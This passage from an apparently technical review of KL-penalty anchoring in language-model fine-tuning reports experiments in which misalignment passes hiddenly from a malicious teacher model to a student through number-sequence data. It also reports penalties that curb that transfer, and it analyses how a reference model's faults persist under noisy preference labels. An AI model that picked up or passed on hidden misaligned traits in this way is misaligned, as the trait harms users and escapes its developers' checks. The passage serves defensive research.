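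| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

A penalty on the first pass alone preserved 91% of the gain in maths and almost entirely prevented the switch to French. A constant penalty preserved only 30% of the gain. The figures for French are averages over all of training, so the one for "last pass only" includes two passes with no penalty and doesn't show how much French remained at the end. The maths scores still support applying the penalty early.

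These students kept their protection after the penalty ended, which seems to conflict with the fragility that Soligo and colleagues found. One possible reason is that answering in French was incidental to the maths, so once the student could solve the problems in English, the data may have pushed it less towards French. In emergent misalignment, the harmful answers are the task itself, so the pressure continues. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. They also could not reliably transfer misalignment to their students, so their schedule remains untested on a trait that matters for safety.

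In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) transferred misalignment from a malicious teacher to a student based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. A penalty aimed only at this trait reduced the rate to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the number task. An ordinary KL penalty that reduced the rate at least as much lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

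The targeted penalty tracks the probabilities of a fixed set of probe answers that distinguish a malicious model from a neutral one, and applies only when they move outside a narrow band. It generally does little harm to performance because it leaves the model free to change in every other way, though it lowered Llama's accuracy by about 4 points in the animal-preference tests. To use it, a developer has to know which trait to look for.

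Hidden transfer was much weaker when the teacher and student were different models. In a separate experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time with a Qwen teacher, 0.4% with a Llama teacher and 0% with a Gemma teacher. Such transfer is therefore probably a smaller risk in Maiya and colleagues' recipe, where GLM taught other models, than in Dhoot and colleagues', where the teacher was a copy of the student.

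### When the reference is wrong

An anchor also preserves the reference's faults. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the relative probability of two responses is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]/\beta}$$

If two responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio of their probabilities exactly. Even when the better response earns more, it may not become the more likely one. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and repeats a common myth otherwise, and the correct answer earns 0.2 more reward. The optimal policy answers correctly 45% of the time at β = 0.1 and only 14% at β = 0.5.

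An overconfident reference makes this worse. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot, where the reference imitates an expert. If the reference's actions vary very little in situations far from the expert's examples, the KL term and its gradients can grow without limit. In a language model the penalty stays finite, but a model that always gives a response the reference would give one time in a trillion still incurs a penalty of 27.6 nats, however good the response is.

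Noisy labels turn this into a dilemma. Take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and suppose many labellers compare the two. The exact DPO optimum then depends on how often the reference is right, how often the labels are right, and β:

| Reference right | Labels right | Policy right at β = 1 | Policy right at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 73% | 6% |
| 20% | 60% | 27% | 94% |

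The strong anchor limits the damage bad labels do to a good reference in the first row, but it also limits how much good labels can improve a bad reference in the second. The right value of β depends on whether the reference or the labels are more reliable, which can't be determined from the loss. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) derives a similar dependence for GRPO, where a KL penalty shifts the proportion of wrong labels at which training collapses. Its analysis includes a term for the reference's bias.

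One reply is that removing the anchor only gives the preference data more influence, so a fault that no pair addresses can persist or get worse even without an anchor. For a known fault, a developer can add pairs that target it or start from a better reference model. Stopping training early may also help when labels are wrong. In the same study's experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, half of the labels were wrong, yet early in training the model became more likely to give the correct answer even on the mislabelled examples.

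The dilemma is also easier to manage if the developer sets the penalty separately for each kind of prompt, because a single coefficient would have to compromise between them. Experts can check a few hundred labels and reference responses in each category. The developer can then use a strong penalty where the reference is more reliable, and a weak penalty or none where the labels are more reliable.
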